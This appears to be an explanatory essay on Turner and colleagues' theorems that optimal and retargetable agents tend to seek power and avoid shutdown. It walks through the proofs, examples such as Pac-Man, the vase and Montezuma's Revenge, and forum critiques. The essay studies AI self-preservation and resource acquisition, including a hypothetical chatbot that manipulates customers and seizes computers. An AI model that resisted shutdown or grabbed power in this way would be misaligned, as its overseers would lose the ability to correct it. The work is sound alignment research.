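The vote gives every reassignment the same weight. Turner and colleagues point out in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. In the table, for example, designers who want the agent to go to A would be more likely to produce the first two rows than the other four. The proof doesn't include these likelihoods, and they can't be derived from the orbits.

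### The two option theorems

The first theorem compares states. If $\mathcal{F}(s)$ contains a copy of the undominated part of $\mathcal{F}(s')$, then

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)\ge_{\text{most}}\mathrm{POWER}(s',\gamma)$$

for every discount rate from 0 to 1. In words, a state with more options has at least as much POWER for most reward functions.

The second theorem compares two actions at the same state. Suppose $\mathcal{F}(s\mid a)$ contains a copy of $\mathcal{F}(s\mid a')$, so action $a$ keeps at least as many options open as $a'$. The theorem has two conclusions, each with its own condition.

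If the agent can't return to $s$ after taking $a'$, then for most distributions over reward functions, $a$ leads to at least as much POWER on average as $a'$. The no-return condition ensures that choosing $a'$ now doesn't restrict what the agent does later.

The other conclusion concerns what is optimal. If the agent can reach the states beyond $a$ and $a'$ only by taking one of those two actions (or an exact equivalent) at $s$, then

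$$\mathbb{P}(s,a,\gamma)\ge_{\text{most}}\mathbb{P}(s,a',\gamma),$$

where $\mathbb{P}(s,a,\gamma)$ is the probability that $a$ is optimal. Without this condition, a third action might lead straight to the best places beyond $a$. The agent would then seldom need $a$, however many options lay behind it.

Both theorems also have a stronger part. If the larger set includes an element that has no counterpart in the smaller one and is uniquely best for some reward function, then the reverse inequality fails for every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. In the example, the plan that ends at C is such an element, so the two actions cannot always be evenly matched.

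The paper's running example is a map with a shutdown state and two rooms. The right-hand room has two states beyond its entrance, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The left-hand room is the same except that the agent can stay in only one of the two states and has to return to it after visiting the other. Going right therefore gives the agent every option that going left does, and more, so going right tends to be optimal at every discount rate.

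The POWER of individual states follows the same order. When each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the shutdown state has a POWER of 0.5. The state in the left-hand room where the agent can stay has about 0.59, and each of the two states in the right-hand room has 0.67. The left-hand state has an intermediate value because the agent can collect a high reward in that room's second state only every other step.

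With other distributions, the order can change. Turner and colleagues warn that "most" comparisons hold only for one pair at a time. Shutdown may have less POWER than the left-hand room for most reward functions, and the left-hand room may have less than the right-hand room for most reward functions. These need not be the same reward functions, so the full ordering of all three may not hold for most of them.

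### The proof by swapping rewards

The proof is based on the fact that a plan earns the same reward if two states swap both their rewards and their places in the plan.

Let $W_R(a)$ be the most the agent can earn under reward function $R$ if it begins with action $a$. Let $\phi$ be the swap that copies the options behind $a'$ into the options behind $a$, and let $\phi R$ be the reward function after the swap. Suppose that under $R$ the action with fewer options, $a'$, is strictly better. Then

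$$W_{\phi R}(a')\;\le\;W_R(a)\;<\;W_R(a')\;\le\;W_{\phi R}(a).$$

The middle inequality holds by assumption. The last one holds because the agent's best plan through $a'$ under $R$ has a copy available through $a$, and the copy earns the same amount after the swap. The best plan through $a$ under $\phi R$ must earn at least that much.

The first inequality follows from the same argument in the other direction. Applying the swap twice changes nothing, so any plan through $a'$ earns under $\phi R$ what its copy through $a$ earns under $R$. It therefore can't earn more than the best plan through $a$ earns under $R$.

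Comparing the two ends of the chain shows that $a$ is strictly better under $\phi R$. So the swap turns every reward function that favours $a'$ into one that favours $a$ and lies in the same orbit. It never turns two different reward functions into the same one, because undoing the swap recovers the original. Within each orbit, then, at least as many reward functions favour $a$ as favour $a'$.

In the table, swapping A and B pairs the first row with the third and the second row with the fifth. Each row that favours A has its own partner that favours B. The remaining two rows are partners of each other and both favour B, so four rows favour B and two favour A.

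Turner and colleagues prove the theorem about POWER with the same chain of inequalities, using averages over a distribution. The result about optimality is slightly harder to prove, because an optimal action must be at least as good as every alternative, not just $a'$. The swap must therefore leave the agent's other options unchanged, so the theorem restricts how else the agent can reach the states involved.

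The argument doesn't depend on what the agent is like, whether it tends to want power, or what the states mean. The proof works whether B and C are chocolate and a hug or two ways of running a factory, as long as the symmetry holds.

### Why the option theorems rarely apply on their own

The symmetry has to be exact at every time step, and many simple maps don't have it. In the candy game from the first section, the agent can go directly to *candy*, but it must spend a step at *wait* before reaching *chocolate* or *hug*. No swap of states turns a plan that arrives immediately into one that arrives a step later. The second option theorem therefore doesn't cover the choice between candy and waiting, even though waiting leads to two final states and candy to only one.

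Its conclusion can fail there. The rewards 1, 1, 1, ½ and 0 can be assigned to the five states of the candy game in 20 different ways. With $\gamma=0.4$, going to candy is strictly better in nine of them, waiting is strictly better in seven, and the two tie in four. Candy's advantage comes from the two assignments in which *candy* and *wait* are both worth 1 but *chocolate* and *hug* are worth ½ and 0. The agent loses nothing by spending a step at *wait*, but it then has to move to a state worth at most ½.

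Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetries the two option theorems require are hard to satisfy. For their main result, they avoid this problem by considering an agent so patient that a delay makes no difference to it.

### What happens in the long run

Such an agent maximises its average reward per step over an endless future. Reward from any finite stretch of time does not affect that average, so only the pattern the agent eventually settles into matters.

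The paper describes these patterns as **recurrent state distributions**, or RSDs, which record the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run:

$$\mathrm{RSD}(s)=\left\{\lim_{\gamma\to1}(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)\;:\;\pi\text{ is a policy}\right\}.$$

Multiplying discounted visits by $1-\gamma$ turns them into shares that add up to 1. In the first table, B accounts for 0.9 of the 10 units of time in the plan through B to C. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, B's share approaches 0 and C's approaches 1. If an agent alternates forever between two states, its RSD assigns one-half to each. In an environment with chance events, an RSD can spread over many states.

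A state where the agent can stay indefinitely is called a 1-cycle, because the agent's path returns to the same state in one step. A 1-cycle is a terminal state if every action keeps the agent there. The agent can leave any other 1-cycle.

The main theorem compares two sets of RSDs, $D$ and $D'$, that the agent can reach from the same starting state. Suppose that $D$ contains a copy of $D'$, and that neither set involves any state that also appears in the agent's other undominated RSDs. Then

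$$\mathbb{P}(D,\text{average})\ge_{\text{most}}\mathbb{P}(D',\text{average}),$$

where each side is the probability that some pattern in the set gives the highest possible average reward. Agents that maximise average reward therefore tend to end up in the larger set. The proof is the same swap, with long-run patterns in place of visit distributions.

In the candy game, the step spent at *wait* no longer affects the calculation. The agent has three RSDs, one for each final state. If those states have the rewards 5, 2 and 1 in some order, waiting is optimal in four of the six possible orders.

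More generally, if there are $n$ other final states and all the rewards are different, a given final state is best in only one of every $n+1$ assignments. But the theorem guarantees only an even split, because a single swap satisfies its conditions. Turner and colleagues suspected that more complex environments create stronger incentives. They asked but did not answer whether an environment with a million suitable swaps must have a larger majority than one with a single swap.

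### Shutdown as a single cycle

The result about shutdown is a corollary. Let $x$ be any 1-cycle the agent can reach, and suppose there is at least one other. Then

$$\mathbb{P}(\mathrm{RSD}(s)\setminus\{\mathbf{e}_x\},\text{average})\ge_{\text{most}}\mathbb{P}(\{\mathbf{e}_x\},\text{average}).$$

The left side covers every long-run pattern except staying at $x$ forever. The proof swaps $x$ with the other 1-cycle. The two sets together include every long-run pattern the agent could settle into, so the swap has no other patterns to disturb. If a third 1-cycle exists, the reverse inequality fails.

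The corollary alone has nothing to do with survival. For example, a robot that can stop anywhere in a room tends not to stay forever at the exact centre, because there are so many other places to stop. It may still cross the centre on its way to one of them.

Shutdown is different because the agent can't leave that state once it enters. An agent whose best long-run pattern lies elsewhere therefore has to avoid shutdown completely. The argument applies only if the model represents shutdown as a single terminal state and the agent could settle into other long-run patterns.

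Turner and his co-authors use Pac-Man again to illustrate this. In their figure, a ghost is next to the player on the left, so moving left means immediate death, after which a "game over" screen shows the final position forever. Other directions lead to thousands of other RSDs. For most reward functions, in the sense of orbits, moving left does not maximise average reward. This is the same conclusion as before, but it no longer requires IID rewards.

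The conclusion concerns dying immediately. The screen shows the final position, so dying in another part of the maze leads to a different terminal state, and some of the thousands of alternatives may be other ways to lose. An agent might avoid this ghost to reach the final screen its reward function ranks highest. The agent in this example keeps its options open, and for some reward functions that means dying later.

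The shutdown result also depends on the use of average reward. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critique of the theorems by the philosopher Thorstad (2026), restates the model clearly but applies the second option theorem to shutdown in the two-room map at every discount rate, which goes further than the NeurIPS paper does. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the required copy doesn't exist, because the agent has to pass through a room's entrance before it can settle inside, just as it has to pass through *wait* in the candy game.

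Part of the result also holds for agents that are very patient but not infinitely so. POWER changes continuously with the discount rate, so an action that seeks strictly more POWER in the limit also does so when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left it to future work to connect what is optimal for average reward with what is optimal at discount rates close to 1.

### From final destinations to actions

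The main theorem is about where agents tend to end up, which isn't always enough to predict their next action. The paper's appendix includes the counterexample from the 2020 draft in which the state with more POWER is a detour. In the published version, this example also shows that an action can seek more POWER for most reward functions without being optimal for most of them.

The difficulty disappears when two actions lead to separate sets of RSDs and one set contains a copy of the other. The action that leads to the larger set then tends to be optimal and to seek more POWER. Turner and colleagues think such situations are reasonably common wherever actions are irreversible.

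A patient agent gains or loses a lot of POWER in a single step only when it can't easily step back. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the states' POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$, which is 0.01 at a discount rate of 0.99.

The theorem is connected to Turner's earlier work on side effects, in which he built agents that were penalized for changing their ability to pursue randomly generated goals. These agents tended to avoid irreversible damage even though nobody had told them what to protect. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner said that he had no formal explanation for this in 2019, and that he wrote the power-seeking paper to find out what about the structure of the world makes the method work. The paper includes the example of a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase immediately reduces what the robot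 can do later, so the second option theorem suggests that optimal policies tend not to break it.

Real environments may not have the symmetry the theorem requires. The paper argues that reinforcement learning environments tend to be regular. For example, if a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, the long-run patterns in each room are copies of those in the others. This regularity is plausible for grid worlds and video games, but the paper offers no comparable argument for the world outside the laboratory. It also acknowledges that irregular chance events can prevent an exact match.

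### Where the theorems stop

The published theorems still cover only optimal policies in finite environments where the agent always knows which state it is in. Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to generalise, partly because research in the field aims to bring learned policies closer to optimal ones. But they wrote that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) began their extension of the theory by noting that the real world isn't fully observable and that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal.

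Turner and his co-authors write that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power in the environments that the theorems cover. They acknowledge that designers do have prior information, because they are trying to write a good reward function, but say it may still be hard to find the members of an orbit that don't reward bad kinds of power-seeking. This is a guess about engineering, since the theorem shows only that such members are never in the majority (apart from ties).

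The discussion section then argues that a real-world agent that maximises average reward would generally stop people from deactivating it if it could. The corollary supports this as long as the agent is optimal and the world fits the model. The next sentence repeats the conjecture from version 6 about accumulating resources at the expense of other agents, this time for discount rates close to 1.

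No theorem in the paper covers that step. Like the drafts, the paper doesn't show that having more resources gives an agent a larger set of long-run patterns. The proofs also don't include a second agent whose loss anyone could measure. Turner and colleagues say in the same section that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower others. Thorstad observes that they offer the conjecture without much argument.

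The abstract in the NeurIPS record claims no more than the paper proves. It says that for most reward functions, it is optimal to keep options available and, when maximizing average reward, to head for larger sets of possible terminal states. The conclusion goes a little further and says that seeking control will often involve resisting shutdown "and perhaps monopolizing resources".

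## What did forum readers object to before the paper was accepted?

In the months before NeurIPS accepted the paper, two forum readers studied it closely and reached opposite verdicts. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, spent May 2021 on Turner's work and wrote it up in *Alex Turner's Research, Comprehensive Information Gathering*. He went through the theorems in detail, skipped most of the proofs, and checked his understanding in calls with Turner. He was impressed, because people had been confused about whether competence necessarily involves seeking power, and he thought Turner had cleared this up with a simple definition and only basic mathematics. He also hoped to ask the same questions about policies that are competent but not optimal.

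In his summary, he mistakenly explained the POWER of a state as roughly how many reward functions have an optimal policy that passes through it. That is closer to optimality probability, which can conflict with POWER, as the detour example from the 2020 draft shows. Turner's comment under the summary clarified which distributions the results cover but didn't correct this mistake. If a sympathetic reader with access to Turner confused the two ideas, others probably did too.

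The less favourable reader, apparently Ofer Givoli, commented under *Environmental Structure Can Cause Instrumental Convergence*, Turner's 22 June 2021 post presenting the new results. Givoli had already debated Turner under the username "ofer" and is thanked in the paper's acknowledgments. The commenter reported having spent probably more than 40 hours on the paper and its earlier versions. The comment concerned version 7, dated 1 June 2021, which Turner had submitted to NeurIPS.

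### Which environments do the theorems cover?

According to the abstract of version 7, optimal policies tend to seek power in environments with certain symmetries. Ofer could find no simple description of these environments, and counted about 19 non-trivial definitions that a reader had to work through to identify them. Ofer also asked why it was useful to prove things about these environments in particular. A commenter on Turner's 2019 post, who understood instrumental convergence very well, had similarly complained of not understanding the paper after hours of reading.

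Turner replied with examples, including Tic-Tac-Toe, Pac-Man, a room with a vase, and SafeLife, a game that researchers use to study side effects. He added that the argument about shutdown covers a large class of environments by itself. Asked why the theory was useful, he compared it to a hammer he had already bought that worked whenever he used it. His examples are weak evidence, because a handful chosen by the theory's inventor can't show how common such environments are.

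Shimi agreed that the option theorems are restrictive, but said that the long-run theorems cover the many cases in which one action leads to more long-run behaviours than another. He found this class of cases intuitive and thought it captured many real situations where people worry about power.

Ofer was right that the paper lacked a simple description, and Turner agreed that it needed a cleaner explanation. Shimi's version leaves out a condition without which the claim is false, which shows why a simple description was hard to write.

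### The one-way street

Ofer's counterexample has five states in a row. The agent can stay in its current state or move to the next, but it can't go back, and the last state represents shutdown. The table assumes a very patient agent and rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Position | POWER here | POWER at the next position | Share of reward functions for which moving on is optimal |
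|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

At position 1, the car can choose among five places to stop. Position 1 is the best of these for only one-fifth of reward functions, so the car should drive on for the other four-fifths. Staying always leaves the car with more POWER than driving on, but driving on is better for most reward functions at each of the first three positions.

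Ofer accepted that the theorems don't cover every environment, and asked which condition this one violated. Turner answered that the long-run patterns available after one action must not overlap with those available after the other. Here the patterns do overlap, because a car that stays where it is can still go anywhere further down the street later. Turner agreed that the paper did not state this principle and that it should. Because of the overlap, staying is not the usual choice, although Shimi's description implies that it should be, since staying keeps more long-run behaviours available.

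Turner also pointed out, again correctly, that most of these agents never enter the last state, shutdown, which is the best place to stop for only one reward function in five. But Ofer had asked about the claim that optimal policies seek POWER, and on this street most of them give it up one step at a time, even though most also avoid shutdown.

The objection had some effect on the text. Ofer had already raised a similar example against a sentence in version 6 that described actions allowing strictly more control over the future as "always" instrumental. Turner had conceded that the sentence was poorly worded. In the published paper, Turner and colleagues state the condition that the two sets must be separate.

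### Breaking the vase now or later

Ofer also disputed the claim in version 7 that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking a vase. Ofer pointed out that an agent with no interest in the vase has no reason to avoid breaking it. For goals that do concern the vase, any reward function can be turned into another by swapping the rewards of each state with an intact vase and the matching state with a broken one. This pairs every goal that favours preserving the vase with one that favours breaking it, so the goals that favour preserving it can't be a majority.

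Turner at first called Ofer's premise factually wrong. After Ofer spelled out the swap, Turner said he saw the point and narrowed his claim. He wrote that most agents won't break the vase *immediately* but may tend to break it eventually, depending on the balance of final states. Ofer thought the same swap refuted the narrower claim too.

A small model separates the two questions. A robot spends one step at a first position and then stays at a second forever. It can break the vase on entering the first position, on entering the second, or never, and it can't repair it. This gives four states after the start, since the vase can be intact or broken at either position. The four states have different rewards, the model covers all 24 possible orders of those rewards, and the robot discounts future rewards very little.

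In 12 of the 24 orders, the second position is worth more with the vase intact, so the robot never breaks it. In the other 12, breaking the vase at some point is optimal. Breaking it immediately is optimal only if the first position is also worth more with the vase broken, which is true in six of those 12.

Turner was therefore right about the immediate choice, and Ofer was right that the eventual outcome is an even split. Ofer's swap doesn't settle the immediate choice because it turns the plan "wait, then break" into "break, then restore", and the robot can't restore a broken vase. The published paper says that optimal policies tend to avoid *immediately* breaking the vase.

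Even the corrected claim depends on whether the robot can stand in the same cell as the intact vase. Ofer asked whether it could in the diagram Turner had drawn to support the claim, but the thread has no answer. If the vase blocks its cell, breaking it gives the robot a new place to stand. Nothing in the intact room corresponds to that place, so the copy that the theorem requires may not exist.

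### Ghosts that move at random

The Pac-Man example relies on the shutdown corollary, which applies only if the player can settle with certainty in some state other than immediate death.

Ofer pointed out that this fails if at least one ghost always moves at random. The "game over" screen shows where the ghosts are, so a player who stays alive can't be sure of reaching any particular final screen. Each plan leads to a probability distribution over many screens. Relabelling states can't turn one certain outcome into such a distribution, so neither the corollary nor the main theorem applies.

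Here the theorem's conditions fail, and its conclusion can also be false. Suppose moving left into a ghost leads to one known screen, and moving right leads to one of two others with equal probability. If the three screens are worth 10, 9 and 0 in some order, moving left is better in four of the six possible assignments. If they are worth 10, 1 and 0, moving right is better in four of the six, so neither action is better for most assignments in every orbit.

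Giving the surviving player a choice doesn't always help. Suppose moving right offers two corridors, each leading to one of two screens with equal probability, and the five screens are worth 100, 99, 90, 0 and 0. These values can be assigned to the screens in 60 distinct ways, and dying immediately is better in 32 of them. Staying alive leaves more outcomes open, but the player can only choose between gambles, and a gamble is often worth less than a good outcome that is certain.

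Ofer asked for an example of an environment where every transition was random and the main claim still applied. Turner's next reply was about the vase. An example with a single decision is easy to construct. The required swap exists if moving left leads to a fair coin toss between two screens, and moving right offers a choice between two such tosses over other screens. But the odds have to match exactly, which is plausible for coins and much less plausible for anything outside a designed game.

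Ofer was right on this point, and the published paper only partly addresses it. Its discussion section mentions the general difficulty with chance events but leaves sets of patterns that are "almost similar" to future work. The paper keeps the Pac-Man example without warning that it depends on predictable ghosts. The example may well be sound for the original game, where, according to Ofer, the ghosts move at random only while they are "frightened" and unable to kill, and a player can avoid frightening them.

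### Whether to cite the paper as a proof

Ofer advised against using the paper for outreach even if a leading conference accepted it, and especially against citing it as a formal proof of a core alignment argument. Its title could suggest that it was such a proof. Ofer thought the paper addressed only one of the instrumental aims Bostrom had listed, self-preservation, because the claim about resources was now a conjecture rather than a theorem. An influential critic of AI safety arguments within the effective altruism movement also seemed to have taken an earlier version as a formalisation of the whole instrumental convergence thesis.

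Turner strongly disagreed with nearly all of this, or thought it criticised him for claims he hadn't made. He pointed out that his post and the paper both warned that the results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. He agreed that nobody should cite the paper as proving a core alignment argument, but said this advice had been useful a year earlier, when the paper was very different. He said he had already hedged his claims more carefully than most work he could recall did, and that he would add no more caveats unless someone showed him a "specific blatant oversight".

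Shimi agreed that the paper didn't discuss the different instrumental aims separately, but noted that it presented itself as dealing with a special case of the thesis.

Turner had the stronger argument on the narrow question of what the paper claimed to prove about superintelligence. But the cautions Ofer found in version 7 were mostly about agents that can't see the whole state and policies that aren't optimal. They did not cover the limits on which environments qualify. The hedging was still insufficient in June 2021, because the vase sentence needed the word "immediately" and the Pac-Man example needed a condition about the ghosts.

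### Who decides what counts as a state?

A related dispute had begun in May. Ofer imagined a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the modeller includes the blog in the state, otherwise identical situations count as different states whenever the student reached them by different routes. The map of possible states becomes a tree in which every state has the same number of branches. With independent, identically distributed rewards, all states then have equal POWER.

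A log of an agent's actions can erase the difference between being on and being off. Suppose an agent has two buttons, and the log keeps recording its presses even after shutdown. Each sequence of presses then leads to a different state instead of the same off state, so an agent that is off has as many futures as one that is on.

Turner replied in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* (2021). He had once thought that the results rested on subjective modelling choices, but had changed his mind. An engineer who builds an agent decides what it observes and what actions it can take. Those decisions, together with how the world responds, fix the states and the transitions between them. Turner agreed that optimal policies would tend to die at once if the red ghost in Pac-Man really stood for five googolplex different "game over" states, as a sceptic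 might suggest. But the suggestion is a claim about how a particular agent encodes its screen, and anyone can check that it is false.

Shimi agreed with the conclusion but thought that this only moved the subjective choice to the design of the agent. A designer could encode Pac-Man with just three states (the start, the ghost, and living happily ever after), and then staying alive would no longer count as seeking more power than dying. Turner answered that he wasn't claiming there was one correct design. He said that to make a prediction, one considers the designs people might use, the goals they might give each one, and what the theory implies in each case. He thought it plausible that the choice of encoding makes little difference in practice, but did not yet claim that it does.

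Ofer then proposed a sales chatbot whose state is all the text written so far, including messages sent after the customer has closed the browser. Turner agreed that POWER is equal everywhere in this model, and concluded that it contains no instrumental convergence, because nothing can take away the agent's ability to write. Ofer objected that a capable enough chatbot might manipulate the customer and seize control of computers to increase its sales. Turner replied that this was an argument about one goal, while the thesis concerns most goals. After several more comments, they discovered that Ofer was imagining a state that recorded the position of every atom, while Turner was imagining one that contained only text.

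The confusion involved a real puzzle, because adding a log that affects nothing shouldn't change whether an agent has reason to avoid shutdown. Turner answered that the log changes which goals are possible. Goals about the world don't depend on the log, so a distribution over them favours staying on just as it did before. But the log also allows goals about the agent's own actions, and these can favour any behaviour. Turner quoted his co-author Rohin Shah, who had noted that even a robot that constantly twitches maximises a utility function that rewards each twitch. Once these goals get equal weight, most goals favour nothing in particular.

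Ofer countered that the log need not be artificial. In a deterministic world with reversible laws, the present state generally reveals every past action, unless two actions would have had the same effect. Turner replied that ordinary records, such as security camera footage, stop reflecting the agent's choices once the agent is destroyed. Ofer's exception supports Turner, because whatever a switched-off machine might have "chosen" has no effect on what follows. Ofer then replaced shutdown with a robot that is locked in a box but can still move things around inside. Such a robot could have as many distinguishable futures as a free one, and counting futures with independent rewards would give the two equal POWER.

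Turner was right that a modeller can't choose states at will once an agent exists, but for agents that nobody has built, someone has to guess the encoding. Ofer's examples also show that the result depends on which goals are counted. Ofer and Turner both thought that giving more weight to goals with short descriptions might fix this, and Turner noted that one can define POWER with such a distribution. But the conclusion then depends on an assumption about which goals are likely, as well as on the structure of the environment.

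### Whether optimal policies are worth studying

In a separate thread, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that reasoning about optimal policies was misguided even when the environment fitted the theorems. He argued that the optimal human, judged by reproductive fitness, would probably be born knowing a vast amount, which doesn't help predict what people do. Likewise, he thought a randomly initialised neural network trained on a random reward would probably get stuck early and never form anything like a goal.

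Turner answered that researchers often use training algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy, and that anyone who thinks a design is safe in practice but unsafe at the optimum should be able to explain why. He also saw optimal agents as a simplified case to solve first, as a physicist might begin with a spherical cow. Ngo replied that some simplified models mislead, and compared this one to a spherical cow with infinite weight. He said that almost none of the convergence proofs apply to the neural networks people actually use. He also knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the video game StarCraft, but could still say that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, would not take over the world.

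Turner's best reply was that people can often predict what a strong agent won't do. He couldn't say how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he was confident that Kasparov wouldn't let him deliver checkmate in two moves. If people can see that most goals are better served by staying switched on, a much more intelligent agent can see it too, even if that agent isn't optimal.

This covers agents that pursue the reward but fall short of the optimum, but it doesn't address Ngo's other point, that the goals an agent learns may be very different from the reward functions used to train it. Training might, for instance, be good at producing agents that follow rules but bad at producing agents that plan towards outcomes. Agents trained on almost any reward function could then perform well without developing instrumental goals. Turner accepted that this was important, but remained highly sceptical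 that his idealised theory made anyone reason worse. He later added a note to the thread saying that Ngo had been "very right", and that failing to listen had been a serious error that made his own work much less impactful.

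## Does the result hold for agents that are not optimal?

The 2021 theorems cover only optimal agents, which choose perfectly, but Turner soon concluded that optimality was not essential. He argued this in a forum post about satisficers, which are agents that settle for anything good enough, and then in a second NeurIPS paper with his earlier co-author Prasad Tadepalli. In that paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replace optimality with a property they call retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing a parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect its choices to other outcomes.

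### A ghost, a cherry and an apple

In the simplest example, Pac-Man can move left into a ghost, or move right and end the game with either a cherry or an apple. A utility function assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings in some order. The six possible orders form one orbit, a set of goals that differ only in which outcome gets which value.

If the ghost is worth 10, an agent that maximises utility goes left, to the ghost. Swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's sends the agent to the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's sends the agent to the apple. Two of the six possible orders of the values favour the ghost, and applying both swaps separately to each gives the four different orders that favour a fruit.

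The general definition has the same structure. Let $\theta$ be the parameter, let $A$ and $B$ be two sets of outcomes, and let $f(A\mid\theta)$ be the probability that the agent ends up with something in $A$. The decision rule is **retargetable** from $A$ to $B$ in $n$ ways if every orbit has $n$ permutations $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ that meet three conditions for every $\theta$ in the orbit that favours $A$:

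1. Each permutation reverses the preference, so that $f(B\mid\phi_i\theta)>f(A\mid\phi_i\theta)$.
2. Each $\phi_i\theta$ is a parameter that the modeller allows.
3. Two different permutations never turn parameters that favour $A$ into the same parameter.

The main theorem then follows by counting. Each parameter that favours $A$ has $n$ variants that favour $B$, and no variant counts twice, so in every orbit at least $n$ times as many parameters favour $B$ as favour $A$. In Pac-Man, $n$ is 2. The 2021 paper had left open whether a million suitable swaps guarantee a larger majority than one swap does. The theorem shows that they do if they meet the third condition.

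That condition is easy to overlook. Turner and Tadepalli construct an artificial rule under which three of the six orders lead to the ghost. Each of the three has two swaps that lead to a fruit, but these six swaps produce only three different orders, so the split between fruit and ghost is even rather than two to one.

### Agents that settle for less, or choose with noise

A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes whose utility reaches some threshold. It might seem safer than a maximiser, because it doesn't push any goal to an extreme. A Boltzmann-rational agent can pick any outcome, but is exponentially more likely to pick those with higher utility. It chooses outcome $x$ with probability

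$$\frac{e^{u(x)/T}}{\sum_{y}e^{u(y)/T}},$$

where $u$ is the utility function and the temperature $T$ sets how noisy the choice is. The table gives each agent's chance of ending with a fruit, for a satisficer with a threshold of 3 and a Boltzmann-rational agent with $T=1$.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Maximiser | Satisficer | Boltzmann-rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.007 |
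| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.993 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |

The Boltzmann-rational agent behaves almost exactly like the maximiser, but the satisficer does not. In four of the six orders, the ghost and one fruit both reach the threshold, so the satisficer is equally likely to choose either. In the other two, only the fruits reach it, so it favours a fruit, and it favours the ghost in none of the six.

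This still satisfies the theorem, which ignores ties. According to the caption of the corresponding table in the paper, two-thirds of the orders strictly favour a fruit under every rule shown, but this is wrong for the satisficer. Averaged over all six orders, though, each of the three agents ends with a fruit two-thirds of the time.

The swapping proof from 2021 also works for these agents, with probabilities of selection in place of optimal values, because the agents have two features. First, they respond only to the utilities of outcomes, not their names, so swapping the utilities of the cherry and the ghost also swaps their chances of being selected. Second, an agent is always at least as likely to pick something from a set as to pick one particular member of it.

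Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for any decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, provided that the larger set contains $n$ copies of the smaller one and the swaps leave the full set of options unchanged. The agent need not prefer high utility to low. Their examples include agents that minimise utility and agents that draw a few options at random and take the best.

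The result also covers quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximisers. A quantilizer ranks its options by utility and picks at random from, say, the top tenth, weighted by a starting distribution. The proof covers only a uniform starting distribution. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the result extends to distributions that give every option in the larger set at least as much weight as any option in the smaller one. A starting distribution that strongly favoured ordinary, harmless behaviour wouldn't meet that condition, so the result doesn't rule out this safer kind of quantilizer.

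### Decision rules that escape

The argument fails for an agent that walks into the ghost whatever its parameter, a rule Turner and Tadepalli call "stubborn". No permutation changes the agent's choice, so the rule isn't retargetable from the ghost to the fruit.

An agent that always takes the cherry also can't be redirected, yet it counts as retargetable under the definition because it never favours the ghost, so there is no preference for the ghost to redirect. An agent that picks one of the three endings at random qualifies for the same reason. So does a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses the ghost only if the number is 1. Five of the six numbers avoid the ghost, which makes the rule a valid instance of the theorem even though it has nothing to do with ambition.

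On the forum, Turner gave imitation learning as a more practical exception. A program trained this way copies the behaviour in its demonstrations and has no utility function whose values anyone could swap. He suggested that designers might prefer a less flexible way of directing an AI system, since the flexibility that lets them choose its task also creates many settings under which it seeks power.

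The results in the table don't require agents to choose optimally, but they still assume that an agent always brings about the outcome it chooses. Real agents may lack this ability. A program that presses Pac-Man's buttons at random usually dies early, whereas one that picks a random ending and steers toward it usually has to survive for a while first. Turner and Tadepalli draw the same distinction between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination. To apply to machine learning, the theory also has to cover agents that don't know how to achieve their goals.

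### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli address this question using *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is hard for learning programs because rewards are rare. The parameter is now the reward function that the designers use in training, and $f$ is the probability that training produces an agent that behaves in a certain way. This change matters because the argument no longer requires the trained agent to pursue the reward. It only requires that swapping rewards changes what training produces.

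The argument begins with the agent's first move, a choice among five actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. A simple learner tries actions for 100 trials, remembers the reward from each, and then repeats the best one it found. If it picks an action at random with probability $\epsilon$ on each trial, its chance of ending up with the best action is at least $1-(1-\epsilon/4)^{100}$. This lower bound is about 92% when $\epsilon$ is 0.1 but only 22% when $\epsilon$ is 0.01, so the proof assumes a fair amount of exploration. With that much exploration, at least four times as many reward functions teach the learner some other first action as teach it to climb down.

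This has nothing to do with power, as Turner and Tadepalli point out. If the agent would die unless it climbed down, the same count would favour death by four to one. The count favours survival only if the rewards are for later outcomes, since staying alive makes more of those available. The conclusion therefore depends on which parameter is permuted.

They next assign a reward to every screen the agent could see after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the agent leaves the first room, because rooms, scores and inventories can combine in many ways. If there are $n$ times as many screens that require leaving as screens that don't, at least $n$ times as many reward functions favour leaving as favour staying. The paper doesn't estimate $n$. The agent in this proof finds the best of all possible sequences of 1,000 moves. With five actions there are about $10^{699}$ sequences, so nobody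 could run such a planner.

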